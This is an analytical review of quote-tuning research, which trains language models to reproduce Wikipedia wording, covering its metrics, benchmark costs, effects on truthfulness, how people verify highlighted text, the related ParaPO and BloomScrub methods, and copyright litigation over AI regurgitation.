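Training a model for one purpose can make it worse at others, so Zhang and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B-Chat on four standard tests before and after quote-tuning. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of tasks that earlier models did poorly on, many of which require several steps of reasoning. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description.

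| Test | Untuned | Quote-tuned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.38 | 45.65 | −0.73 |
| GSM8K | 20.92 | 19.79 | −1.13 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.21 | 39.47 | −0.74 |
| HellaSwag | 75.51 | 73.96 | −1.55 |

These losses are small compared with an increase of more than half in quoting, and some may be due to chance. On GSM8K, the tuned model solved 261 of 1,319 test problems instead of 276, which is about the difference one would expect between two equally good models. HellaSwag has around 10,000 items, so its fall of 1.55 points is less likely to be chance. All four scores fell, so the tuning probably does reduce performance slightly.

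The four tests cover only part of what people use a chat model for. The standard procedure for MMLU and HellaSwag compares the probabilities that a model gives to the available options. The model writes nothing, so these two tests can't detect a change in how it writes. A model that leans more on encyclopaedic phrasing might write worse letters or stories, or follow instructions about tone less well, and none of the four tests would detect it. Zhang and colleagues leave experiments with a more varied set of instructions to future work.

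The paper also reports these scores only for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which solved about a fifth of the GSM8K problems before tuning and so had little mathematical ability to lose. Llama 3.1 is considerably better at such problems, and the paper does not show whether it remained so after quote-tuning.

### Span length, human readers and other corpora

The paper doesn't report how long the quoted passages are, but evidence from other models suggests that most are short. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on average, 8 to 15 per cent of the text chat models write in response to ordinary prompts overlaps with strings of at least 50 characters on the web. The untuned models in the quote-tuning experiments had QUIP-Scores of 30 to 35 on Natural Questions, measured with 25-character runs and against Wikipedia alone. The models and prompts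 differ, but the comparison suggests that a typical QUIP-Score would fall a lot if the minimum length were doubled.

Even much larger models may quote mostly in short spans. Liu and colleagues found that at least three-quarters of the words their fine-tuned models reproduced from books were in runs of five to nine words. Quote-tuning could increase the number of such fragments without reproducing more whole sentences. Recounting the matches in the generated answers at 50 and 100 characters could show whether this happens.

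No people judged the answers, though a reader could quickly tell whether a matched phrase contains the answer or is only the wording around it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the quotations must be relevant and fluent because they are part of answers that score well on adequacy and fluency, but the measures are too coarse to support this. An answer with a Rouge-L of 24 can easily contain a quoted phrase that has little to do with the question, and perplexity does not measure relevance to the question at all.

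The QUIP-Score was also used both to select the training pairs and to measure the result. When a model is trained to raise a score, the score can rise faster than the quality it is meant to measure. Weller and colleagues found that the QUIP-Score broadly agreed with human judgement, but they checked answers from models that had not been trained to raise it. A similar check on 200 answers from a quote-tuned model would take fairly little work and would show whether the agreement still holds.

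All six experiments used Wikipedia, an unusually favourable choice because other websites copy its articles widely. Many professionals would find quotes from laws, medical guidelines and technical standards more useful, but models have probably seen most of those sentences far less often. Weller and colleagues had already built filters for PubMed and the United States tax code, so the tools to test such sources exist. A model tuned on one of these collections might quote it more, or might only learn the common phrases of medical or legal writing.

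### Larger, newer and reasoning models

The largest model tested, Gemma-2-9B, has 9 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2023 or 2024. No published study appears to have replicated quote-tuning on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later studies have other aims. Yin and colleagues included one model from 2025, Olmo3-7B, in their work on detecting training data. *ParaPO* (2025) also uses DPO, but to make models reproduce less of their training text.

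Larger models memorise more, so they should have more text to quote after quote-tuning. But they may also be better at stating facts in their own words, and so need Wikipedia's wording less. The existing results don't show which effect would be stronger. The models with 8 and 9 billion parameters quoted slightly less than Llama-2-7B-Chat before tuning, and tuning raised their quoting by fewer points, but they also differ in training data and β. Testing several sizes of one model family, with β adjusted separately for each, would isolate the effect of size.

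Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, would require a change to the method. If the QUIP-Score covered the whole output, training might fill the reasoning with quotations that the user never reads. If it covered only the final answer, the model could use its reasoning to recall a passage and then copy it out. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, so it might also help them recall exact wording. But it could also lead a model to work out an answer and put it in its own words, which would lower the score.

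## What a matching phrase proves about an answer

A higher QUIP-Score helps a reader only if a match is a reason to trust the claim that contains it. Weller and colleagues built the score on the premise that "anything quoted is grounded and not hallucinated". This is true of the words, since a model that repeats a phrase from Wikipedia did not invent the phrase. But for the match to show that the claim is true, the Wikipedia passage must make the same claim about the same subject and be correct. The match saves the reader effort only if confirming this is easier than looking the claim up from scratch.

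Quote-tuning trains a model only to produce words that are in the corpus. The program that ranks the sampled answers has no information about the original passage's topic or accuracy. Choosing Wikipedia as the corpus makes the original passage more likely to be correct. But people make that choice once, before training, so the training itself doesn't favor true sentences from Wikipedia over false ones.

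Nobody seems to have measured how often a match in a quote-tuned answer comes from a passage about something else. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* reports a related measurement on much shorter strings. Hennigen and colleagues had two language models summarise basketball games from tables of statistics. As a baseline, a program searched each summary for every value in the table and linked each match to that value's field. The links were right 35 per cent of the time for one model's summaries and 46 per cent for the other's, presumably because many fields in the tables hold the same number. When the models wrote down which field each number came from, over 99 per cent of the links were right.

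A 25-character phrase is far less ambiguous than a number, so the error rate for quotation should be much lower. But stock phrases are ambiguous too, because they fit many subjects.

### A copied sentence with one wrong digit

Suppose a model copies a sentence of 120 characters from Wikipedia but gets one digit in the middle wrong. The sentence has 96 runs of 25 characters, and the wrong digit is in 25 of them. If none of those 25 occurs elsewhere in Wikipedia, 71 runs still match, and the score is

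71 ÷ 96 = 74%

This is well above 54.5, the average for the quote-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions, even though the digit may be the only thing the reader wanted to know. The score also depends on where the error is. If the wrong digit is the last character, only one run contains it and the score is 99 per cent.

A display that highlights matches protects against this kind of error better than the score, which reduces the whole answer to one number. Suppose the display marks every character that belongs to at least one matching run. If the wrong digit is the 60th character, the display marks the 59 characters before it and the 60 after it, leaving only the digit unmarked. A reader who checks the unmarked text will therefore check that digit.

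The display can still fail when an error produces another common phrase. According to the Wikipedia reference in Zhang and colleagues, the fourteenth season of *Grey's Anatomy* "premiered on September 28, 2017". If a model wrote 26 instead of 28, its answer would contain "premiered on September 26", which is exactly 25 characters long and very probably occurs in articles about other programmes. The display would mark the wrong digit along with the words around it. Dates often appear in fixed phrases like this, and they are among the details readers are most likely to need to check.

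An unmarked digit doesn't prove an error either. The model may have given a newer figure than the one in the corpus, or the corpus may have a stray space next to the number.

### Three printed answers

The quote-tuned answer about Cadbury corrected the number of countries but got the owner wrong. It scored 73.8, almost the same as the sentence with the wrong digit. The corrected claim is that Cadbury sells its products in over 50 countries, while the Wikipedia reference says that it "operates in more than 50 countries". These claims could differ, because a company can sell chocolate in a country where it has no operations.

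Some of the answer's matches probably have nothing to do with Cadbury. The answer ends with the list "the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, and New Zealand", which is 73 characters long and likely to occur in articles on many subjects. If the whole list matches, it supplies 49 of the answer's 293 matching runs, or about a sixth. Those matches would not be evidence that Cadbury sells products in New Zealand.

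The answer also credits the figure of 50 countries to the company's website. The model answered from its weights and had no access to a website, so it may have invented this attribution. A reader who trusted it would go to the wrong place to check the figure, which the model may have learned from Wikipedia.

The quote-tuned model wrote that the phrase "monkey's uncle" probably originated in the United States "in the late 19th or early 20th century". The answer scored 52.9, but the reference dates the phrase to around 1925, decades after the start of the model's range. The words giving the range are 38 characters long and could apply to many idioms, songs or dishes. They may all match Wikipedia even if no article used them about this phrase.

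The tuned answer also omits the origin given in the reference, a sarcastic remark by creationists who rejected the idea that people descended from apes. It is still better than the untuned answer, which scored 33.0, put the origin in the mid-to-late 19th century and suggested that the phrase may have begun as a racial slur, a theory the reference does not mention.

The reference paragraph contradicts itself. It says that the phrase first appeared at the Scopes Trial, the prosecution of an American teacher for teaching evolution, but it then cites an example from an Ohio newspaper of 8 February 1925, and the trial took place that July. At least one of these statements is wrong, yet a model could copy either one exactly.

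The untuned answer about the 802.11a wireless standard is correct, but only four of its 56 runs match. Quote-tuning raised the answer's score and lengthened it from 80 characters to 318, but the number of runs that match nothing also rose, from 52 to 199. Someone who asked for one number now has more unmarked text to check, including a claim that the standard dates from the late 1990s, which the reference doesn't mention.

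### Truthfulness on misleading questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether quote-tuning makes answers more truthful in general. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people, and models trained on human writing, to repeat common misconceptions. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, quote-tuned on Natural Questions as before.

Two other language models judged the answers, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. Zhang and colleagues made these judges by fine-tuning davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on human ratings from the benchmark's creators. The original judges were based on a smaller version, curie, which is no longer available for fine-tuning. Because of this change, the results may not be comparable with older ones. The paper doesn't report how often the new judges agree with people.

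The first three rows of the table are the published results, in per cent. The last two follow from them by subtraction.

| Type of answer | Untuned | Quote-tuned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 54.2 | 61.8 | +7.6 |
| Informative | 92.0 | 89.5 | −2.5 |
| Truthful and informative | 46.6 | 51.5 | +4.9 |
| Truthful but uninformative | 7.6 | 10.3 | +2.7 |
| Informative but untruthful | 45.4 | 38.0 | −7.4 |

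An answer can count as truthful without being useful. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, the quote-tuned model replied that it had no information about the cooking abilities of rats. The judges rated this truthful, because it makes no false claim, but uninformative. A model that answered every question this way would get a nearly perfect score for truthfulness. Of the 7.6-point rise in truthfulness, 2.7 points come from truthful but uninformative answers and 4.9 from answers that are both truthful and informative.

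Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to Wikipedia's reliability. In their account, a model that draws more on a reliable source gives more truthful answers, even though the training doesn't directly reward truth. But they also describe the tuned model as more conservative and more inclined to decline to answer, which suggests that the improvement may instead come mainly from greater caution.

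The printed answers offer some support for both. Asked what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the untuned model said yellow and the tuned model said white, a straightforward correction. Another question asked who said that insanity is doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results. The untuned model replied that people often attribute the line to Albert Einstein, and the judge marked this untruthful. The tuned model said the same but added that it is unclear whether Einstein said or wrote it, and this counted as both truthful and informative. So caution may explain some of the 4.9 points as well as the 2.7.

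Declining to answer more often can't explain the whole gain. Before tuning, 50.7 per cent of the informative answers were truthful (46.6 ÷ 92.0). If the model had only stopped giving informative answers to some questions it used to get wrong, that share would have risen to 52.1 per cent (46.6 ÷ 89.5). It rose to 57.5 per cent (51.5 ÷ 89.5), so many answers must have changed from false to true while remaining informative.

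The model also can't decline to answer in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because it has to choose among fixed answers. The model's score rose from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent when there was one correct choice and from 45.3 to 47.9 when there could be several. These gains are much smaller, and the first amounts to about 21 questions, which could be partly chance. A preference for caution could help here as well if some of the correct choices are cautious. For example, the benchmark's best answer to the insanity question is that there is no consensus on who said it first.

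Three further tests could separate the two explanations. One is to calculate QUIP-Scores for the TruthfulQA answers, which the paper doesn't report, and check whether answers that changed from false to true match Wikipedia in the words that made them true. Another is to tell both models to answer every question without hedging. A third is to train another copy of the model to quote a less reliable corpus, such as posts from a web forum. If Wikipedia's reliability explains the improvement, this copy should be less truthful than the one trained on Wikipedia. If it improves just as much, the cause is more likely the training itself.

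TruthfulQA measures whole answers, so it can't show whether the matching phrases are true more often than the rest. The hand check by Weller and colleagues comes closer, because it compares answers with different amounts of quotation. They found hallucinations in 20 per cent of answers in the lowest quarter of the QUIP-Score scale, 22 per cent in the second, 12 per cent in the third and 6 per cent in the highest. Within the lower half of the scale, then, answers with more matching text were no less likely to contain hallucinations.

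On Natural Questions, quote-tuning moved Llama-2-7B-Chat's average score from the second quarter to the third. That shift is not enough to predict a fall in hallucinations from 22 to 12 per cent, because the samples were small and a model trained to raise the score may learn to add matching phrases without making its answers more accurate.

### Whether marked text helps people check

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an AI system's explanation improves a person's decisions only if it helps the person verify the system's answer. They compiled 29 comparisons from published studies in which people made decisions with AI advice and an explanation. The explanation made it possible to verify the answer in only five of them. Those five were also the only clear cases in which the explanation helped the person and the AI do better together than either did alone.

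Highlighted text helps explain an answer when it lets the reader check it. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that confirms it. The reader can see at once that the answer is right. If a system instead classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it, the reader still has to read the review to check the classification.

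Highlighting in a quote-tuned answer resembles the Einstein example, except that the highlighted words are in the model's own sentence and the reader doesn't see the Wikipedia sentence they match. To verify the claim, the reader would need to see the original passage.

When people do have the original, exact quotation saves them a good deal of time in checking an answer. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), 31 crowdworkers judged whether the cited sources supported each sentence in answers to 480 questions. They were fastest when the answers consisted mainly of word-for-word quotations. Paraphrasing the same material increased the time by over 40 per cent. The slowest answers to check were those that GPT-4 wrote freely and another program then supplied with citations, which took three times as long as the quotations.

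Worledge and colleagues explain that someone checking an exact quotation only has to make sure it isn't out of context, whereas someone checking a paraphrase also has to make sure the meaning hasn't changed. But their quotations were easier to check than quote-tuned text would be, because they averaged 14.5 words, stood in quotation marks and had citations to their sources. A match in a quote-tuned answer can be as short as five words and has no quotation marks or citation.

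Heavy quotation also made the answers less useful. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The answer made of quotations described both films and their directors but never stated that the directors came from different countries. The crowdworkers rated answers that quoted less as more useful, even though those answers took longer to check.

People can check an answer faster without finding more errors. Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. In some summaries, the researchers had replaced one number with another that differed by at most two, an error much like the wrong digit in the copied sentence. Half of the summaries each person saw had references showing which field a number came from. With the references, people took 20 per cent less time and felt slightly more confident, but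 they were no better at finding the errors.

In another experiment, highlighting made people worse at finding errors. *HoT* (2025) describes prompting a model to tag the important facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them. In the experiment, 63 students judged whether answers were correct, either with these facts highlighted or without. Highlighting cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. It also raised accuracy from 78.8 to 84.5 per cent on correct answers, but lowered it from 72.2 to 54.8 per cent on wrong ones.

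Students accepted 45 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw highlights, compared with 28 per cent when they didn't. Highlighting can still raise overall accuracy if most of the model's answers are right, but on these figures the model must be right more than about 75 per cent of the time. Even then, readers miss more of the model's errors, which is a poor trade-off when one missed error could do serious harm.

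People may trust any sign of support, whatever it contains. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but trusted answers less when they had checked the citations.

The kind of supporting text also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check details that an AI system had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The paragraph group worked faster than the full-article group and judged the answers about as well.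 The explanation group was also fast but accepted more wrong answers. In most cases, they were reading a model's argument for the answer instead of the evidence.

Highlights in a quote-tuned answer fall somewhere between the paragraphs and the explanations, because they mark real matches with a source but show the reader only the model's text. If people respond to them as they did to the highlights in *HoT*, they may check answers less despite seeing no more evidence.

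A display could also warn readers about errors. The system in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) checks a chatbot's claims against the data it analysed, and marks supporting data in blue and inconsistencies in red. A string-matching program can't produce the red marks, because a phrase with no match may be an error, a paraphrase, or a fact that the corpus doesn't contain.

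No published study has tested how people use quote-tuned answers. A good test would show people the same answers with and without the matching phrases highlighted, with errors planted both inside and outside those phrases. It would record how long people took and how many errors of each kind they found. Highlighting should help people find errors outside the matches, because it directs attention there. If it also made them miss more errors inside the matches, a model that quoted more would produce more text in which people are likely to miss errors.

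## Training a model to quote less, or only when asked

DPO, the training method behind quote-tuning, can also make a model quote less. Chen, Brahman and colleagues used it this way in *ParaPO* (paraphrase preference optimisation) to reduce regurgitation, the verbatim reproduction of training text that nobody asked for. For example, a model might include a published sentence in a speech that a user wants written from scratch. Reciting the Gettysburg Address on request draws on the same memory, and they hoped to keep that ability.

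### Preferring the paraphrase

The method starts by finding passages the model has memorised. Chen and colleagues drew a million web pages at random from the Pile, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and had it write the next 32. They kept the 16,000 passages that the model continued most accurately, as measured by Rouge-L. Models differ in what they memorise, so the researchers had to run the search separately for each one.

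A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then paraphrased each passage at about the same length. In one recruitment text, "It is a place where your expertise will be valued" became "This is an environment where your skills will be recognized". The original and the paraphrase form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the paraphrase. Unlike the answers paired in quote-tuning, these texts are standalone passages, and the preferred one comes from another model.

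To measure unrequested copying from web pages and books, Chen and colleagues gave the model the openings of passages that were not in the training pairs and counted the continuations with a Rouge-L above 0.5. They also asked for stories, poems and speeches, and measured how much of the writing was made up of 11-word runs that occur in the Pile. To measure quotation on request, they asked for the openings of named out-of-copyright books and poems, and applied the same Rouge-L threshold to the first 50 words. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent.

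| Training | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Quotation on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning the test books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO on memorised passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Unlearning trains a model to give a low probability to a chosen set of texts, in this case the collection used for the book test. It stopped the model from copying those books but had little effect on copying from web pages and none on copying in creative writing. ParaPO reduced all three kinds of copying, although its training pairs came only from web pages.

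The model also lost nearly all its ability to quote on request. The training pairs don't show whether anyone asked for the exact words, so the model learned to avoid memorised wording in general. Quotation on request fell by 94 per cent, while copying from web pages fell by only 35 per cent. The change was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where quotation on request fell from 31.0 to 12.5 and copying from web pages from 35.3 to 29.5.

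For web pages, random passages produced about three-quarters of the reduction that memorised ones did, so much of the effect there may come from a general shift towards the style of the paraphrases. For books, they produced only about a fifth, so memorised pairs seem to teach the model something more specific. Chen and colleagues found further evidence of this in 10,000 documents kept out of the ParaPO training. ParaPO lowered the model's probabilities most for text that had been easiest for the model to predict, and so was most likely to be memorised.

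Tuning reduced long copies more than short ones. In the model's stories, the share of 11-word runs that occur in the Pile fell from 17.3 to 14.0 per cent, while the share of five-word runs fell only from 99.0 to 98.4 per cent. The QUIP-Score counts runs of about five words, so a model might stop reproducing paragraphs and still keep much of its score. But the Pile is so large that it contains almost any ordinary five-word phrase, and comparing the stories with Wikipedia alone might show a clearer fall.

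ParaPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B's general ability more than quote-tuning reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.5 on GSM8K, while Llama-2-7B-Chat's losses were about one point. With ParaPO, Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.1 points on MMLU but gained 3 on GSM8K.

### What instruction tuning already changes

Ordinary chat training already removes much of the copying. Tulu 3 is a chat model trained from Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO and reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that the web score fell from 33.4 to 22.1 after the fine-tuning and to 19.9 after the full training. Over the full training, the book score fell from about 16 to 1.2 and the creative-writing score from 17.3 to 8.7, while quotation on request rose slightly, from 26.5 to 28.0.

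The format of the test may explain some of this fall. A base model continues whatever text it receives, but a chat model may treat the beginning of a passage as a message and reply to it. That can't explain the result for creative writing, where neither model had a passage to continue. Tulu 3 also still recites when asked, so the wording must remain in its weights.

The chat models used for quote-tuning had already gone through instruction tuning, which may have trained them to avoid exact wording. Some of their gain in quoting may come from undoing that tendency.

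### A switch in the system prompt

Chen and colleagues used a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the user's messages, to tell Tulu 3 to write only original text. The score for requested quotation fell from 28.0 to 17.3, but the score for unrequested copying in creative writing fell only from 8.7 to 8.4.

They then trained the model to respond to such an instruction. They put one of two system prompts, "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", at random before each pair. With "Copying: No", the paraphrase was still the preferred text. With "Copying: Yes", they swapped the two, so the model learned to prefer the memorised original.

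| Version of Tulu 3 | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Quotation on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ParaPO | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Told not to copy | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Switchable, copying off | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Switchable, copying on | 14.4 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 21.0 |
| Switchable with general data, copying off | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
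| Switchable with general data, copying on | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

When trained on paraphrase pairs alone, the model copied almost nothing with copying turned off, but its answers became much worse. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses another language model to compare chat answers with those of a reference model, fell from 32.8 to 5.2. Chen and colleagues therefore made half of the training data general preference pairs from Tulu 3's own training. This raised the score to 23.9 with copying off and 34.8 with it on. The model trained on the mixed data recalled 27.5 per cent of the requested quotations with copying on and 10.5 per cent with it off.

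The "Copying: Yes" pairs resemble quote-tuning in teaching a model to prefer memorised wording. But the model did not quote more after training, even with copying on. Quotation on request fell by half a point, and copying from web pages fell from 19.9 to 16.1. Marking the memorised text as preferred in half of the paraphrase pairs preserved the model's recall of whole passages but did not improve it.

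This doesn't contradict the gains from quote-tuning, because a model can raise its QUIP-Score with scattered short phrases. The recall test requires much of a 50-word opening in the right order, which a model can't produce if it never memorised the passage. The model may also have learned little about quoting from the pairs. It could already complete the passages in them, so training could lower the loss by making the paraphrases less probable without changing what the model writes. In the mixed version, only about a quarter of the pairs favoured memorised text. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on reversed pairs alone, which would be a fairer comparison.

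A switch between more and less quoting could still be useful in quote-tuning. During training, one system prompt, for factual questions, could accompany pairs that prefer the more heavily quoted answer. Another, for letters and stories, could accompany the same pairs with the preference reversed. Neither paper tests this.

### Lyrics and news articles in court

Copyright is the most visible pressure on developers to suppress quotation. In *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a German court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics. GEMA, the society that manages German songwriters' rights, had sued over nine well-known songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court found that simply asking ChatGPT for a song's lyrics could make it reproduce large parts of them almost exactly. Some answers contained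 invented lines, but the court considered the originals still recognisable.

The court also held that lyrics memorised by the model count as a copy even if they exist only as numerical values in its parameters, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the model they were. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI had argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and contain no specific texts, that users' prompts determine the output, and that the European exception for text and data mining covers training.

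OpenAI appealed the ruling in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reported that there was still no final decision at the end of July 2026. By then the same Munich chamber had also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an AI music company. But courts disagree about whether models store their training data. In 2025, a British court concluded that the model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images did not.

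If higher courts accept the Munich reasoning, training a model not to quote may not be enough. ParaPO leaves memorised passages in the weights, and its switchable version can still recite them. To avoid storing a copy, a developer would have to prevent memorisation during pre-training, as the Apertus team tried to do. But the Munich court relied heavily on what ChatGPT wrote, so if nobody could get a model to recite a passage, a claimant would find it harder to prove that the model contains a copy.

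The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing parts of its articles almost verbatim. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called such regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero". According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI stated in an October 2026 brief that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000.

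The publishers dispute that the available logs give a fair picture. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (The New York Times, 2026), they ask the court to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their work, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. They also want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

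Even an accurate count of copies in conversations would measure the whole service, including any filter between the model and the user. Moreno (2026) reported in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in February 2026 to answer questions about its "Project Giraffe", which the plaintiffs describe as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs. If OpenAI was blocking copies when the sampled conversations took place, the model may have produced more of them than users saw.

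### Filters that block or rewrite copied text

A provider can block copied text by filtering the model's output, without retraining the model. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, reportedly blocks verbatim matches of more than 150 characters, six times the length of the QUIP-Score's runs. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the 150-character figure from a 2022 paper, so the limit may have changed. A filter with that limit would let through the copied sentence of 120 characters in the earlier example of a wrong digit. It would also let through most quote-tuned text if its matches are as short as the evidence suggests.

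Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose BloomScrub, which rewrites the copied parts of an answer instead of blocking the answer and leaving the user with nothing. Four of its five developers also created quote-tuning, and both methods use the matching program from *Data Portraits*. In BloomScrub, that program's Bloom filter holds every 25-character run of the texts that the model should not copy.

BloomScrub looks up every run of an answer in the filter and joins overlapping matches, so 40 matching runs in a row count as one quotation of 64 characters. If a quotation reaches a chosen length, BloomScrub gives a second language model the answer and a list of the quotations, asks it to rewrite them, and checks the new version. If a long quotation remains after a set number of attempts, BloomScrub can refuse to answer.

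A Bloom filter never misses a stored run, so when refusal is switched on, no exact copy above the limit can reach the user. At worst, a false match causes an unnecessary rewrite or refusal. The check also ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, so it can catch copies that the QUIP-Score misses because of them.

To make the test demanding, Zhang, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the articles it was supposed to avoid copying. They used 28,000 articles from the New York Times in one experiment and 10,000 from CNN and the Daily Mail in another. The model then had to continue an article from its first 200 tokens. Without protection, about a fifth of its outputs contained more than 100 consecutive copied characters.

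| Articles and method | Outputs with a copy over 50 characters | Outputs with a copy over 100 characters | Longest overlap with the real continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, BloomScrub | 10.9% | 0.0% | 54 characters |
| New York Times, with refusal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 characters |
| CNN and Daily Mail, BloomScrub | 5.6% | 0.1% | 50 characters |
| CNN and Daily Mail, with refusal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42 characters |

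Without protection, the longest overlap was 542 characters for the New York Times and 314 for CNN and the Daily Mail. With a system prompt against copying, it stayed at 542 for the New York Times and rose to 575 for CNN and the Daily Mail. Rewriting caused little loss of knowledge. On questions about facts in the New York Times articles, the score for agreement with the correct answers fell from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent.

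Many of the copies that survived rewriting contained long names. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is 62 characters long, and no rewrite can change it without losing the name. With a limit of 50 characters, the system would refuse to give an answer that used it. The name would also add up to 38 matching runs to a QUIP-Score, which counts them as evidence of quotation. Neither program distinguishes a name from a borrowed sentence.

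Exact matching also misses copies of plot and character. Chen and colleagues had Tulu 3 write stories that might resemble existing fiction. With ParaPO, the share that reused many of the original's events fell from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent, but the share that reused several of its characters rose from 5.9 to 6.4 per cent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BloomScrub doesn't solve this problem either.

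The filter could itself create a legal problem. A filter of every run is enough to rebuild the text, so a company that holds one would be keeping something close to a copy of the works it wants to protect.

A service could use quote-tuning and BloomScrub together, with Wikipedia as the trusted corpus and a separate filter for protected works. The two methods would conflict over any text that is in both Wikipedia and the filter, such as song lyrics quoted in a Wikipedia article.

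### Privacy and originality

Rewriting doesn't protect personal information, because a phone number stays the same when the sentence around it is paraphrased. Zhang and colleagues warn in the quote-tuning paper that hostile users might use similar methods to extract sensitive text from a model. They add that, if the methods work, auditors could use them to find out what a training set contained.

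To reward a model for matching private records, an attacker would first need a filter of those records, which requires access to the text or to someone else's filter. A more likely danger is that training a model to quote Wikipedia also makes it more prone to repeat other text it has memorised. The quote-tuning experiments measured matches only with Wikipedia, so they can't show whether this happens. Researchers could test it with Pythia, whose training data includes emails from the energy company Enron, by running the prefix test on those emails before and after quote-tuning.

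Originality matters most in writing that the user will present as new. Chen and colleagues found that 22.3 per cent of the 11-word runs in speeches by the untuned Llama-3.1-8B also occurred in the Pile, compared with 12.4 per cent in its poems. The figure for Tulu 3's speeches was still 16.8 per cent, which ParaPO reduced to 10.6. Someone who delivers such a speech could be accused of plagiarising sentences they didn't know were copied. Quote-tuning would make this more likely if its effect carried over from questions to speeches.

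### Public sources and Wikipedia's licence

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers must limit the corpus to "trusted, public sources such as Wikipedia" to prevent privacy violations and copyright infringement. They also call for proper attribution of copyrighted material.

Restricting the corpus to Wikipedia removes much of the risk, since its text is unlikely to reveal a secret and its contributors have agreed to let others reuse it. But contributors keep the copyright and release their work under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. Anyone may copy the text, even commercially, if they credit the source, identify the licence and indicate any changes. People who publish an adapted version must also release it under the same licence or a compatible one.

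A bare quotation from a quote-tuned model meets none of these conditions. The model doesn't mark the copied words or link to the article, and the Bloom filter can't supply the link. A general notice that answers may contain text from Wikipedia would be easy to add, but it wouldn't lead a reader to the article or its contributors.

The licence probably makes no difference for most matches, because copyright doesn't protect facts and a phrase such as "won the award a record six times" is very unlikely to be original enough for protection. Attribution matters more for whole sentences and paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues would prefer these longer quotations, so the better quote-tuning works, the more often its output would need a credit.

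Some corpora can be quoted at length without any duty to give credit. The text of United States federal law, for example, is in the public domain, so a model could freely quote the tax code. To quote Wikipedia at length, a service would have to look up each long match in a full index, such as infini-gram's, and add a link to the article, which the reader could also use to check the claim.

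## Giving the reader the source of the words

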